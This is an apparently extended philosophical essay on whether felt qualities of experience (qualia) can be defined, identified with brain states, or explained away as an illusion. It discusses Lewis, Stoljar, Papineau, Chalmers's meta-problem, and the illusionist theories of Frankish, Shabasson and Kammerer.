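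Mathematicians define almost everything in set theory by means of one relation, membership, which they do not define at all. They can still prove that it differs from the subset relation, which holds when every member of one set is also a member of another. A subset of a subset of a set is always a subset of that set, but a member of a member need not be a member. If a team is a set of players and a league is a set of teams, no player is a member of the league. In symbols, with ∅ for the empty set:

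> ∅ ∈ {∅} and {∅} ∈ {{∅}}, but ∅ ∉ {{∅}}

So a person can have conclusive grounds for distinguishing a property that she can't define. But this example gives the realist only limited support, because the proof depends on axioms about membership, and a functionalist can say that these axioms fix the meaning of "member" just as Lewis's platitudes fix the meaning of "pain". If no set of relations captures how pain feels, the realist's word for that feeling must get its meaning in some other way, presumably from examples.

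G. E. Moore's view of goodness is closer to what she needs. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he held that nobody can define "good", just as nobody can explain yellow to a person who doesn't already know it. He argued that every proposed definition leaves a question open. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can agree that the crowd at a hanging enjoyed itself and still ask whether its pleasure was good. If the two words meant the same, this would be like asking whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property, different from pleasantness, although he could not say what the difference was without using the word "good".

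But such a question can be open even when there is only one property, as with water and H2O. Like Chalmers's further question, it counts against the claim that "pain" means F, but not against the claim that pain has turned out to be F.

### Differences and instances

A mother may tell her identical twins apart without being able to say how. She knows there are two of them because she has seen them together. Similarly, the most direct way to learn that two properties differ is to find one without the other. If a realist found a state that played the pain role but didn't hurt, she would have to use "hurt" or a similar word to report it. That would be no objection to her discovery, since anyone who reports a discovery about something has to refer to it somehow. Her difficulty is that her clearest cases, such as zombies and Block's China-body system, are imaginary.

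The supposed difference can also be described without the word "feel". Tartaglia says that red as we experience it exists only from the perspective of the person experiencing it, whereas a flower's redness is there for everyone to see. He thinks that trying to show that an experience, conceived in this way, is physical is as hopeless as trying to show that our conceptions of a square and a circle are conceptions of the same thing. A physicalist can answer that one person may have a special way of finding out about a state that others can find out about by other means. I can feel my heart pounding as nobody else can, while a doctor watches the same heartbeat on a screen.

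Vitalists couldn't define the life force, but their worse problem was that they could detect it only through the growth, reproduction and other activities it was supposed to explain. Once biologists had explained these chemically, nobody had any reason left to believe in the force. Dennett's comparison between qualia and *élan vital* would be damaging if people recognised their own pain only by what it made them do. But a woman with a toothache doesn't have to watch herself wince to find out that it hurts. Dennett can reply that she is responding to her own dispositions, but both sides still agree that she can directly pick out something going on in her, which vitalists could never do with the life force.

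A realist about qualia need not be able to recognise every instance of them. In *Hidden Qualia*, Shiller uses examples such as redness, pain and déjà vu to settle what the word "qualia" means, and argues that we can't rule out qualia that introspection fails to detect. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons and uses information from the senses to help guide movement, but it has few connections with the regions where we form beliefs about ourselves. If activity there felt like something, we would probably have no idea. Shiller concludes only that we should stay open to this possibility. But if he is right, someone can understand a word for felt qualities and still miss many of the things it applies to.

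Recognising pain is not by itself evidence that pain differs from F. People recognised water for thousands of years but could not tell from this whether it was H2O. The critics' argument therefore succeeds only if the realist has no evidence of a difference, and realists usually reply that being in pain gives them this evidence.

### Acquaintance

This reply appeals to acquaintance, a direct awareness of a quality that doesn't depend on describing it or inferring it from anything else. Adams gives the example of going to see Warner Sallman's painting *Head of Christ*. He knew it from many reproductions and didn't much like it, but went mainly because he was curious what it looked like. He wanted to know something about both the painting and the experience of seeing it. Lewis could allow that Adams came away with new descriptions of the experience and new abilities to recognise and imagine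 it. Adams replied that he had gone for something else, which he had in the seeing itself. He found it hard to put into words, but he thought he observed it at least as surely as the words on the page in front of him.

Evidence can be good even if it is hard to share. The only witness to an accident may know that there was a car, although she has no photograph and can't describe it well. She may not be able to tell from what she saw what sort of engine it had. Similarly, someone may be sure by acquaintance that her pain has a certain quality without knowing whether that quality is a neural or a functional property.

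Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, is a physicalist who accepts acquaintance. She argues that nobody can be aware of what appears to be a pain when no pain exists, because the pain is part of the thought about it and an experience can't differ from how it appears. Illusionists reject both premises. Balog still thinks the pain may be a brain state.

Balog also doubts that anyone could explain acquaintance in neutral terms. She imagines people, whom she calls yogis, who refer to some of their brain states directly, by having them, much as we refer to our pains. These states don't seem special to the yogis, who admit they have no idea what the states are. If we describe the yogis' concepts without using any words for consciousness, the description will fit our concepts of pain equally well, so it will omit whatever acquaintance adds. If Balog is right, a critic who professes not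 to understand "feel" won't understand "acquaintance" either. The realist can offer acquaintance as evidence, but it won't help her define anything.

### Revelation

To infer a difference from acquaintance, the realist needs a premise about how much she learns through acquaintance. The boldest premise is revelation. *The Argument from Revelation* (Stoljar 2006) states it as the thesis that anyone who has an experience knows its essence, or is in a position to know it. If this is true and your toe itches, you have nothing left to learn about the nature of itches, only incidental facts such as whether someone else had a similar itch. By contrast, someone can know he has a diamond in his pocket without knowing anything about its chemistry.

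Suppose that Jones has an itch and has never heard of the brain state with which a physicalist identifies itching. The following claims can't all be true:

1. Anyone who has an itch is in a position to know its essence.
2. Jones has an itch.
3. It is part of the essence of an itch to be a certain brain state.
4. Jones is not in a position to know that his itch is that brain state.

The second and fourth claims just describe Jones, so someone who believes in revelation has to reject the third. She doesn't need to say what an itch is instead, so the argument appeals to a realist who has no property to name. But Stoljar points out that the same reasoning would refute someone who identified itches with thoughts in the mind of God, or with an arrangement of pumpkins. It would leave only the view that itches are basic items, distinct from everything else in the world. A realist who relies on revelation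 must therefore reject almost every informative theory of felt character, including theories that nobody has thought of yet.

Stoljar sees no reason to believe revelation, the thesis that someone who has an experience is in a position to know its essence. He contrasts it with two more modest principles: that someone who has an experience is in a position to know that she has it, and that she understands what it is. A fox in pain may understand in some simple way what pain is, but it is hard to believe that it is in a position to know the essence of pain. Revelation follows from the principle about understanding only if we add that whoever understands an experience knows its essence.

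Some things may be completely understood by anyone who grasps them at all. Lewis suggested the relation of part to whole as an example. The realist needs a reason to class pain with this relation rather than with diamonds. She might cite Kripke's observation that we pick out heat by a sensation it happens to cause, whereas we pick out pain by the way it feels. But Stoljar (2005) objects in *Lewis On Revelation* that pain could differ from heat in this way without being like the part–whole relation.

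### A property that nearly fits the name

Lewis rejected revelation too, but he thought it was part of our ordinary notion of experience. Lewis (1999), in *Should a materialist believe in qualia?*, an essay that first appeared in 1995, answered his own question "Yes and no". He took "qualia" to name whatever occupies a certain role in common-sense psychology. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, gathers from Lewis's writings eight things that common sense says about a person who has an experience:

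- She is in an inner state with typical causes and effects.
- The state carries information.
- It disposes her to believe that information.
- There is something it is like for her to have the experience.
- She knows what it is like to have it.
- She can imagine, remember and recognise it.
- She knows that she is having it.
- She knows exactly what it is, in a demanding sense that requires knowing its essence.

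The last item is revelation, the claim that having an experience reveals its essence, which Lewis called the identification thesis. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, and people in pain knew its essence, they would all know that their C-fibres were firing. Since they don't, a materialist has to say that nothing fits the whole description. Lewis thought that physical states probably fit most of it, and that a thing can deserve a name without fitting the description perfectly. Physicists similarly kept the word "atom", which once meant something indivisible, after they learned to split atoms.

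Lewis thought there was no settled answer to how good a fit is good enough, and that the choice might be partly political. An opponent who wants materialism to look bizarre is entitled to call the materialist's qualia bogus. A conservative materialist like Lewis is just as entitled to say that qualia exist and we are only somewhat mistaken about what they are like. But when he applied the same method to colour in *Naming the Colours* (1997), he ruled out any theory on which colours don't exist, we can't detect them, or material things never have them.

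On Lewis's account, the realist can state a difference without using the word "feel": having a quale in the full sense reveals its essence to the person who has it, while having a brain state or a state with a functional role does not. But this helps the realist only if something has that feature. Lewis thought common sense includes this thesis, known as revelation, because so many philosophers find it obvious. Stoljar doubts that people who have never done philosophy could find a thesis about essences obvious. If common sense doesn't include revelation, the materialist has no compromise to make on this point.

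Adams complained that Lewis had eliminated far too much. Lewis did leave room for a kind of acquaintance. Suppose I see a masked man climbing out of a window with a sack, and the man is Fred. I then know of Fred that he is a burglar, though I have no idea who he is. Lewis thought someone could likewise know of a physical property that it was a quality of her experience without knowing which property it was. Adams had wanted to learn from the painting what the qualities of his experience were like, and he thought Lewis offered him only the knowledge that he stood in some relation to them.

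Robert Stalnaker and Wolfgang Schwarz have argued that Lewis's own theory of knowledge prevents him from consistently rejecting revelation. On that theory, you know whatever is true in every possibility where your experience and memory exactly match your actual ones. If your pain is C-fibre firing, your C-fibres are firing in every possibility with a matching experience, so you know that they are. Stoljar replies on Lewis's behalf that two experiences may match because they play the same role. You could then have a matching experience in a world where pain is nonphysical, so you could not know from experience and memory alone that your C-fibres are firing. This reply makes Lewis's position consistent, but a realist who thinks that experiences match only if they feel the same, whatever their roles, can't use it.

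### Realists who name a neural state

Some realists can say exactly what a functional description leaves out. *On Leaving Out What It's Like* describes how philosophers who think that inverted and absent qualia refute functionalism can retreat to physiology and identify felt qualities with the neural states that play the relevant roles in human beings. If pain is N1, the neural state that played the pain role in the example of the six platitudes, then a description of the role leaves out N1.

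Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, counts Block and Papineau among the recent defenders of mind–brain identities. Given Block's objections to functionalism, it is natural to read him as identifying conscious states with neural states. Papineau is a less clear case. He often uses pain and C-fibres as his example, but he says he is neutral on whether conscious states are neural states or more general ones, such as having some state or other that plays a certain role.

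Tartaglia doubts that such philosophers can remain realists. In his view, Place and Smart saw in the 1950s that they would have to give up the ordinary conception of experience, while their successors hope to keep it. How serious this problem is depends partly on what the ordinary conception includes. Nobody can say that pain is N1 and keep all of that conception if it includes revelation, but the identity theorist may have nothing to give up if it includes only the other items on Stoljar's list.

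The realist still has to answer someone who asks why N1 should feel like pain. Papineau replies that identities need evidence but no explanation. We can ask why Samuel Clemens had a second name, or how anyone knows that he was Mark Twain, but it makes no sense to ask why he was Mark Twain. Papineau thinks the same is true of pain and the firing of C-fibres. Once we accept that they are identical, we can explain why damage hurts and why people pull away from what hurts them, provided that bodily damage makes C-fibres fire and their firing makes people pull away.

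Levine agrees that nobody can explain why a thing is itself, but in *Purple Haze* (2001), which Morris quotes, he uses this point against physicalists. He says that people who seem to want an explanation of an identity really want evidence for it or an account of how one thing can have two very different properties. If I marvel that the man in front of me is the little boy I met twenty years ago, I am wondering how one person could be both. But someone can accept all the evidence that pain is C-fibre firing and still sensibly ask why it feels as it does. Levine calls such identities "gappy". He thinks the simplest way to make sense of the question is to suppose it concerns two properties, one felt and one physical. He presents this as a challenge to physicalists, not as a refutation.

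Morris questions the assumption that Levine and Papineau share. If "water is H2O" stated only that something is itself, it could not help to explain anything. Yet identity theorists use it in explanations such as this one:

1. Lowering the average energy of H2O molecules makes them form a lattice.
2. Water is H2O, temperature is the average energy of molecules, and freezing is the forming of a lattice.
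3. So lowering the temperature of water makes it freeze.

The identities let us move from one description of a fact to another, but they also let us derive further identities. Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne, and Samuel Langhorne is Sam Clemens, so Mark Twain is Sam Clemens. Morris sees no reason to call the reasoning about water an explanation but not the reasoning about Twain. It can therefore make sense to ask for an explanation of a true identity, and our being able to ask why pain is C-fibre firing does not show that the two are distinct.

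This weakens Levine's challenge but does not remove it. Morris admits that explanations of this kind are not deep, and they would hardly satisfy someone puzzled about pain. If we told her that pain is the state Jones is in, and that this state is C-fibre firing, she would still ask why it hurts. Levine can say that people do not keep asking such questions about water. Papineau thinks they keep asking about pain only because they have not really accepted the identity.

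### What an identification has to earn

Saying that pain is N1 is also a claim, and a realist's inability to name a rival property is no evidence for it. Papineau reports Jackson's view that materialists would have no basis for such claims unless they could deduce them a priori from the physical facts. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, also hold that a reductive explanation of experience fails without such a deduction. Papineau finds Jackson's standard too strict. Nobody could deduce from physics that today is Tuesday. And discovering that H2O expands on freezing, as water does, would be good evidence that water is H2O, even if expanding had nothing to do with the meaning of "water".

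If ordinary evidence is enough, correlation is the obvious place to start. Suppose neuroscientists find that people report pain when and only when they are in N1. At least four hypotheses fit this finding:

| Hypothesis | A person in N1 | A silicon copy that plays the pain role without N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pain is N1 | In pain | Not in pain |
| Pain is having a state that plays the pain role | In pain | In pain |
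| Pain is a distinct quality that a law of nature ties to N1 | In pain | Not in pain |
| Pain is a distinct quality that a law of nature ties to the role | In pain | In pain |

Building the silicon copy would not tell us which hypothesis was true, because the copy would say it was in pain under all four hypotheses. Even if we knew exactly when pain occurred, we could not use this to tell an identity from the corresponding law. McGinn, in *On Mind-Brain Relations*, accordingly calls the identity theory speculative. We could discover that Superman is Clark Kent by watching Clark Kent change his clothes and fly off, but nobody can watch anything comparable happen to a pain. A defender of the theory might reply that nobody discovered that water is H2O by watching such a change either, and that chemists accepted the identity because of how much it explained.

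An identity is simpler than a law, because it requires one property where the law requires two. But a simpler theory is better only if it accounts for all the evidence, and many realists think that acquaintance gives them evidence that the identity does not account for. Simplicity is also little help in choosing between N1 and the pain role. Illusionists can claim that their theory is at least as simple, because it has no felt quality to identify with anything.

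By Block's test, which Morris quotes, we should accept an identity if it gives us explanations we would otherwise lack, takes away none we already have, and creates no new puzzles. Levine's question about why N1 hurts may be a new puzzle, so his dispute with Papineau matters here too. An identity theorist can explain why an anaesthetic relieves pain by saying that the drug stops N1, and that N1 is pain. A dualist can give nearly the same explanation by saying that a law of nature ties pain to N1, so the identity adds only a little.

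She gains more when she explains what pain does. Papineau relies on the causal closure of the physical, the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes whenever they have causes at all. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Pain causes physical events, such as wincing.
2. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Wincing does not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
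4. So pain is something physical.

A dualist can deny the first premise, as Jackson once did, or the second, but neither option is attractive. For anyone who accepts the premises, the argument is better evidence than correlation, because it counts against the two hypotheses in the table that treat pain as a distinct quality. But Papineau acknowledges that it supports an identity with some material property even when we don't know which one, so it doesn't favour any particular candidate. A realist can therefore accept the argument and, without proposing a candidate of her own, refuse to identify pain with N1, with the pain role or with a representation of damage until someone gives her a reason to prefer that property to the others.

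## Whether the belief that something is missing can be explained away

A realist who refuses to identify pain with N1 or with a causal role relies on her conviction that pain is something more. That conviction affects what she says and writes. If brain processes would have produced it whether or not anything had felt character, it may be poor evidence that describing pain as N1 or as a causal role leaves something out.

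### The meta-problem

The hard problem is to explain why brain processes come with experience. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, set a different task, which is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. He counts this meta-problem among the easy ones, because thinking and saying things are functions that a mechanism could perform. He uses the term "problem intuitions" for our dispositions to make such judgements, and he treats four kinds as central:

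| Kind of intuition | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanatory | Explaining behaviour does not explain experience |
| Metaphysical | Experience is not physical |
| Knowledge | Mary learns something when she first sees red |
| Modal | There could be a zombie |

Chalmers requires an explanation of why experience puzzles us to use topic-neutral terms, like those in Smart's account of after-image reports, without mentioning how experience feels. If the explanation were that experience is puzzling and we have noticed, we would have to explain experience first. Even a dualist who thinks that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain may be able to give a topic-neutral explanation. If that mind always acted according to the result of some computation, the dualist could explain what people say by describing the computation, just as a physicalist can describe a brain's computations without mentioning neurons.

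Some proposed solutions also apply to cases where people don't usually think anything is missing. David Armstrong compared experience to a stage trick in which a black cloth covers a woman's head against a dark background. The audience mistake not seeing her head for seeing that she has none. In Armstrong's view, we similarly mistake not introspecting that experience is a brain process for introspecting that it isn't one. But as Chalmers points out, a woman whose head is hidden behind someone else's doesn't usually look headless. We also can't tell by introspection what our beliefs are made of, yet few people find it deeply mysterious how the belief that Canberra is in Australia could be physical. A solution has to explain why pain puzzles us so much more than that belief does.

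Chalmers hopes that a solution to the meta-problem would shed light on the hard problem too. White (2020) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that it probably won't. Illusionists expect the most from a solution. Frankish calls their version of the meta-problem the illusion problem, and thinks that solving it will leave no further problem about feels.

### From a complete explanation to an unjustified belief

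Suppose we can fully explain a man's belief in flying saucers by causes that have nothing to do with flying saucers. His belief is then no evidence that they exist. Frankish uses this example, according to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, an online summary of his views that he checked in September 2025. Philosophers call such reasoning a debunking argument. Chalmers states the one about consciousness in two premises, and with the thinking behind them filled in it runs roughly as follows:

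1. There is a complete explanation of our beliefs about felt character in which felt character plays no part.
2. So what we believe about felt character does not depend on the facts about it.
3. So if our beliefs are true, that is only luck.
4. A belief that is true only by luck is not justified.
5. So our beliefs about felt character are not justified.

This argument doesn't show that there is no felt character, just as the man's bad reasons don't show that there are no flying saucers. To get that far, an illusionist has to add that we need a good reason to believe in something so hard to fit into science.

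Chalmers gives three replies, any of which he thinks would be enough. One is that an experience is part of a person's belief about it, much as Balog holds that a pain is part of the thought "this feeling". If so, explaining what I share with my zombie twin, such as our tendency to talk about qualia, does not fully explain my belief. Another is that acquaintance justifies the belief, whatever caused it. An illusionist will deny that we have such acquaintance, and even a sympathetic paper, *On the Meta-Problem* (2019), finds it unclear how acquaintance with what an experience presents could give us data about the experience.

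His remaining reply is the most useful because it doesn't depend on a special theory of belief or knowledge. He argues that there are several senses in which felt character may "play no part" in an explanation.

| Sense in which the explanation is independent of felt character | Does it follow from a solution to the meta-problem? | Does it undermine the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation does not mention felt character | Yes | No |
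| The processes it describes could occur without felt character | Only if zombies are possible | Not obviously |
| Felt character neither causes these processes nor is one and the same as any part of them | No | Plausibly |

A neuroscientist could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing the state of my brain, without mentioning tables. My brain could also have been in that state when there was no table. Neither fact undermines my belief, as long as a table caused it.

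This reply helps physicalist realists most. If pain is N1, and N1 makes people believe that they are in pain, then a neural explanation of the belief already includes pain, described in neural terms. Epiphenomenalists are the most vulnerable to having the belief explained away, because they say that experience has no effect on what anyone writes about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Chalmers quotes, objects that an epiphenomenalist's papers on consciousness could be right only by "a separate and additional miracle".

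Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains for his own view. If the structure of our brains is enough to explain our problem intuitions, it looks like a coincidence that the intuitions are also correct. A Russellian monist can say that felt qualities carry out the processes that have this structure, so they do cause the intuitions. But if something else could have carried out those processes, it still seems lucky that we aren't zombies, or creatures who feel pleasure whenever they complain of pain. Mørch's view of pain suggests that perhaps only felt states could play certain causal roles, which would remove the luck. Anyone who gives this answer has to deny that zombies are possible.

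In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks realists what could justify their confidence once we have explained all their intuitions away. He thinks the answer would probably involve dualism or a mysterious intrinsic subjectivity. A realist who identifies pain with N1 needs neither, but she must defend the identity.

### Pereboom: introspection adds a simple quality

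The first premise of the debunking argument is still unproven, because nobody has the complete explanation it requires. In 2011 the American philosopher Derk Pereboom explored one candidate explanation, on which introspection represents our sensory states as having simple qualities that they don't have.

Chalmers explains the idea by comparison with colour. The visual system has to keep track of which objects are alike, but it has no information about how their surfaces reflect light. It can do this efficiently by labelling them, for example with positions on a red–green scale, a blue–yellow scale and a brightness scale. Objects then seem to have simple colour qualities, although they really have only complicated ways of reflecting light. Introspection similarly has to keep track of which sensory states are alike, and it can't detect the neurons involved, so it labels the states too. A person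 whose brain does this will judge that her experience of a tomato has a simple quality that isn't physical.

The proposal partly explains why beliefs seem less puzzling. We can tell one belief from another by what each is about, so introspection doesn't need extra qualities to distinguish them. But the proposal fits badly with transparency. If someone who attends to her experience of a leaf finds only the green of the leaf, introspection doesn't seem to have added a second quality. Chalmers suggests a variant in which introspection represents a simple relation of awareness between the person and the green, instead of the complicated causal relations that actually connect them.

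### Frankish: a simplified model of one's reactions

Frankish's current theory starts from the effects of a stimulus on us, which *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish 2024) describes as a wave of adjustments in the systems that control attention, expectation, motivation and emotion. He suspects that our ancestors evolved brain systems to monitor these reactions, because social creatures benefit from knowing how things affect them. These monitoring systems produce a simplified model of the overall pattern of reactions, which Closer To Truth calls a "reactivity schema".

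Suppose you burn your tongue. Your attention goes to it, you want relief, you expect the next sip to hurt, and your heart beats faster. On Frankish's account, your brain's model of these reactions represents how much all this matters to you and in what way, but not the separate reactions. You aren't aware of the modelling either, so you judge that you are directly aware of a single awful quality that only you can know. Frankish borrows Dennett's comparison with the icons on a computer screen, which let people manage their files without knowing what happens inside the machine.

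The theory explains transparency more easily. According to the summary, Frankish thinks the brain attaches information about our reactions to its representations of objects, so that the redness of an apple seems to be a striking quality of the apple. Fine differences in shade are harder to explain. Red-17 and red-18 presumably provoke almost identical reactions, yet people can see the difference when the samples are side by side. Frankish could say that the difference comes from perception and that the model only makes each shade seem to have a feel.

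Frankish has also changed what he denies. He used to define phenomenal properties as anomalous, or as properties that we can't describe in functional terms. He now thinks their central feature is that they are supposed to be irreducibly subjective, so that only the person who has them can ever observe them. He says that experiences themselves are real, and *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change* (Frankish, 2025) describes them as "complexes of activated perceptual sensitivities and reactive dispositions". An animal can have these without any inner model of them, so on his view a creature that can't introspect may still be conscious and in pain. This is close to Dennett's answer to Otto, and realists will ask the same question about it, namely why such a complex should hurt.

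### Shabasson: a quality that we infer

Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, does without any inner picture of a feel. He holds that we infer the existence of feels unconsciously, in steps like these:

1. When you see a tomato, a process in your brain classifies your sensory state as the kind that red things normally cause. You become ready to say that you are having a red feel.
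2. You can look at the tomato again to check its colour, but you can't inspect the process that classified your state. Having no way to check this judgement, you take it to be infallible.
3. Nobody can judge something while believing that she has no reason to. So you assume that something justifies your judgement.
4. What really supports it is a neural property that you can't detect. You therefore infer that there is some other property, which Shabasson calls p-redness.
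5. You infer p-greenness in the same way when you see grass. It has to be a different property, or it would justify calling your experience red just as well.
6. You conclude that you know what each is like, since you seem to have told them apart. You aren't aware of having inferred anything, so this knowledge seems direct.

The brain does represent what kind of state it is in, which objects usually cause that state and which other states resemble it. But the neural basis of this classification is lost, and we falsely judge that we are acquainted with a quality that justifies it. He says that when we try to attend to the redness of our experience, "we are contemplating nothing whatsoever".

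Shabasson uses this to explain why feels are so hard to describe. Unicorns don't exist either, but we represent them as having horns, so we can say how they differ from leprechauns. We have no such representation of p-redness, so we have nothing to report. He also expects us to resist nonphysical theories as much as physical ones. If a dualist told us that a certain nonphysical property was the look of red, we could still imagine that property going with the look of green.

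The sixth step is the weakest. Shabasson supports it with the principle that anyone who judges that two seemingly partless things differ in what they are like must think she has grasped both. But a man blind from birth can believe his friends when they tell him that red and green look different, without thinking that he knows how either looks. Shabasson could limit the principle to judgements that people reach by introspection, but he would still need to explain why introspection should leave us thinking that we know a quality, and not merely that our states differ.

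Illusionists have not settled on a mechanism. Gorbachev and Frankish (2025), in *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, use three dimensions to classify the ways introspection might mislead us, which gives eight possibilities. They assess how plausible each is but don't argue for any one.

### What people fail to notice

All three theories require people to make large mistakes when they introspect. Dennett's change-blindness case may be an example. If people's colour qualia were changing before they noticed the image changing, they failed to notice a change in their own qualia.

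A realist can reply that noticing a change requires a comparison. A woman looking at the image may have been right at each moment about how it looked to her then, and failed only to compare one moment with the next. The case would then count against her authority about whether her experience has stayed the same, as the story of Chase and his coffee does, but not against her authority about her present experience.

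Other mistakes concern present experience. Chalmers, a realist, accepts that our visual experience seems detailed across the whole visual field but isn't. Philosophers also discuss a fraternity initiation in which members blindfold a student and threaten to slit his throat with a razor. When an icicle touches his neck, he at first takes the sensation for pain, and only afterwards realises that it was cold. If these descriptions are right, we can't defend felt character by saying that nobody is ever wrong about it.

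But the student did feel something. Kammerer (2019), himself an illusionist, warns in *The illusion of conscious experience* against treating such errors as examples of the illusion he believes in. We can easily imagine a man misjudging what he feels, but we can't easily imagine that everything seems to him exactly as it would in pain when he has no such experience even for a moment. Errors about particular experiences don't show that there are no experiences, just as optical illusions don't show that there are no objects.

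The errors do support a more modest conclusion. Frankish recommends taking people's introspective reports into account without assuming that they reveal the nature of experience, any more than perceptual reports reveal the nature of our surroundings. Many realists could accept this, but those who rely on revelation could not.

### Whether a seeming is already an experience

Realists such as Galen Strawson and Nida-Rümelin think that illusionism defeats itself. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, because its look is distinct from its shape. They hold that pain is different, since seeming to be in pain already hurts, and so an illusion of pain would itself be a pain.

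Illusionists reply that they understand seeming as representation and judgement, and that a brain state can represent a feel without having one. They also don't need to posit an inner spectator who is fooled by the illusion. According to Closer To Truth, Frankish says the whole organism is under the illusion, while many unconscious systems share the work of reacting to it.

Chalmers agrees that illusionism is coherent. He says the mistaken impression of a detailed visual field is just a false judgement and doesn't require a detailed experience of its own. An illusionist can treat every experience in this way.

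Even if illusionism is coherent, the illusionist must also explain how a brain could represent feels if there have never been any. A picture of a horse represents a horse partly because horses played a role in causing it, but feels that don't exist can't have caused anything. Frankish, whom Shabasson quotes, admits that this is "a tough question". Shabasson avoids it by denying that we have any introspective representation of what red is like, which leaves his theory with even less to offer someone who thinks that seeing a tomato involves more than being convinced of something. Chalmers thinks illusionists still need to explain how a mind without felt character could be like *this*, and that an account of our judgements seems to miss what we wanted to understand.

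### Whether anything could outweigh the obvious

G. E. Moore, who thought goodness indefinable, also argued that there is an external world by pointing to his own hands. Chalmers's main argument against illusionism has the same form:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

The argument is valid, and Chalmers finds its first premise more obvious than any philosophical theory that conflicts with it. Strawson is blunter and accuses illusionists of denying something we know with certainty.

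Frankish rejects the second premise. If someone punches him on the nose, he says, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learnt to call pain, and he doesn't deny that such states occur. Hippocrates, similarly, didn't deny that people had seizures when he argued that epilepsy, the "sacred disease", was not a divine affliction. Chalmers thinks illusionists shouldn't give this answer. If "feel pain" has only a functional meaning, they haven't denied what seems obvious, and if it has its usual meaning, they face the hard problem again. He advises them to say instead that nobody feels pain. Frankish and Chalmers disagree here about what the ordinary word "feel" implies, as Niikawa would expect.

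Tartaglia raises a different objection, that physicalist illusionism undermines the evidence for our physical picture of the world. If scientists have never had experiences with felt character, one might wonder what they relied on when they looked at brains. Frankish can reply that they relied on seeing, which he regards as a real capacity to track features of the world. A camera can record a brain scan without feeling anything. This is a good answer unless evidence has to be felt, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

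### Why the illusion would be hard to doubt

Even someone who is sure that she doesn't live in a computer simulation can imagine finding out that she does, but most people can't imagine finding out that they have never felt anything. Kammerer thinks illusionists owe an explanation of this difference, and that earlier illusionist theories don't provide one. Pereboom's comparison, for example, doesn't explain why people accept quite easily that tomatoes lack the simple redness they seem to have, but not that experiences lack felt character.

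Kammerer's explanation is that introspection relies on an innate theory of the mind, which we can neither inspect nor give up. According to this theory, a thing appears to us when we are in an inner state that resembles it as closely as any inner state could. The reasoning then goes roughly like this:

1. A rose appears to you when you are in the inner state that most resembles a rose's being there.
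2. That state is not a rose, so a rose can appear to you when there isn't one.
3. A pain would appear to you when you were in the inner state that most resembled a pain.
4. The inner state that most resembles a pain is a pain.
5. So a pain can't appear to you when there isn't one.

Kammerer thinks the innate theory is false and that none of our mental states makes things appear by resembling them. If he is right, his view is bound to seem absurd to us.

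This affects what the absurdity can prove. We can compare how strongly each hypothesis leads us to expect people's conviction that they have feels:

> new odds = old odds × P(conviction, if feels are real) ÷ P(conviction, if feels are an illusion)

If the conviction that something is missing is almost certain to arise whether or not feels are real, it leaves the odds that they are real almost unchanged. Without an account of the illusion, the probability that we would have the conviction if feels were not real might be low, and the conviction would then favour realism. Kammerer, Frankish and Shabasson are in effect trying to raise that probability. They will succeed only if we have reason to accept their proposed mechanisms apart from the fact that these would produce the conviction.

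Chalmers concedes that his disbelief in illusionism is no evidence against it, because illusionists predict that disbelief. He says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds this obvious, but an illusionist won't accept that as evidence. Chalmers thinks the illusionist's side of this exchange is more interesting but the realist's side is right. A realist can add that an innate mechanism might also explain why we find it undeniable that two and two make four, without giving us any reason to doubt it.

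### Who has the intuitions

If an innate mechanism produces the belief that experience has felt qualities, that belief should be common among people who have never studied philosophy. But if people get it mainly from reading about philosophical zombies, Mandik would be right to doubt that experience seems that way to everyone else.

Philosophers themselves are divided. Chalmers cites the PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, whose results he and David Bourget published in 2014:

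| View of zombies | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16% |
| Conceivable but not possible | 36% |
| Possible | 23% |
| Undecided or another answer | 25% |

In one survey of philosophers, 59% thought zombies were at least conceivable, while 56% accepted physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of the physicalists must have found zombies conceivable, which suggests that many philosophers have a problem intuition and overrule it. However, the respondents knew the arguments and were giving their considered opinions.

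There is less evidence about ordinary people. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported that they are much more willing to say that a robot can see red than that it can feel pain. A philosopher who regards seeing red and feeling pain as felt states would expect people to treat them alike. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people have no concept of phenomenal consciousness that covers both.

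Chalmers replies that people tend to interpret "see" and "feel" differently. "The robot sees red" may mean only that it can detect red things, whereas it is hard to hear "feels pain" without thinking of how pain feels. Someone could therefore say that the robot sees red without supposing that red looks any way to it, but deny that it feels pain because she thinks it lacks feels. If so, the result is compatible with people having concepts of particular feels, such as the feel of pain, even if they have no general concept of a feel. Chalmers thinks those particular concepts are enough for many of the intuitions, such as the thought that your red might be my green.

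A 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo comes closer to the meta-problem. It found that people rated phenomena as harder for science to explain when they were tied to subjective experience or to a person's privileged access to her own mind. But something can seem relatively hard to explain without seeming impossible to explain in physical terms. In 2018, Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable or think that Mary learns something, though he guessed that Mary's story would convince more people. Illusionists have to explain these intuitions even if only some people have them, but Kammerer's appeal to an innate theory would be hard to defend if most people lacked them.
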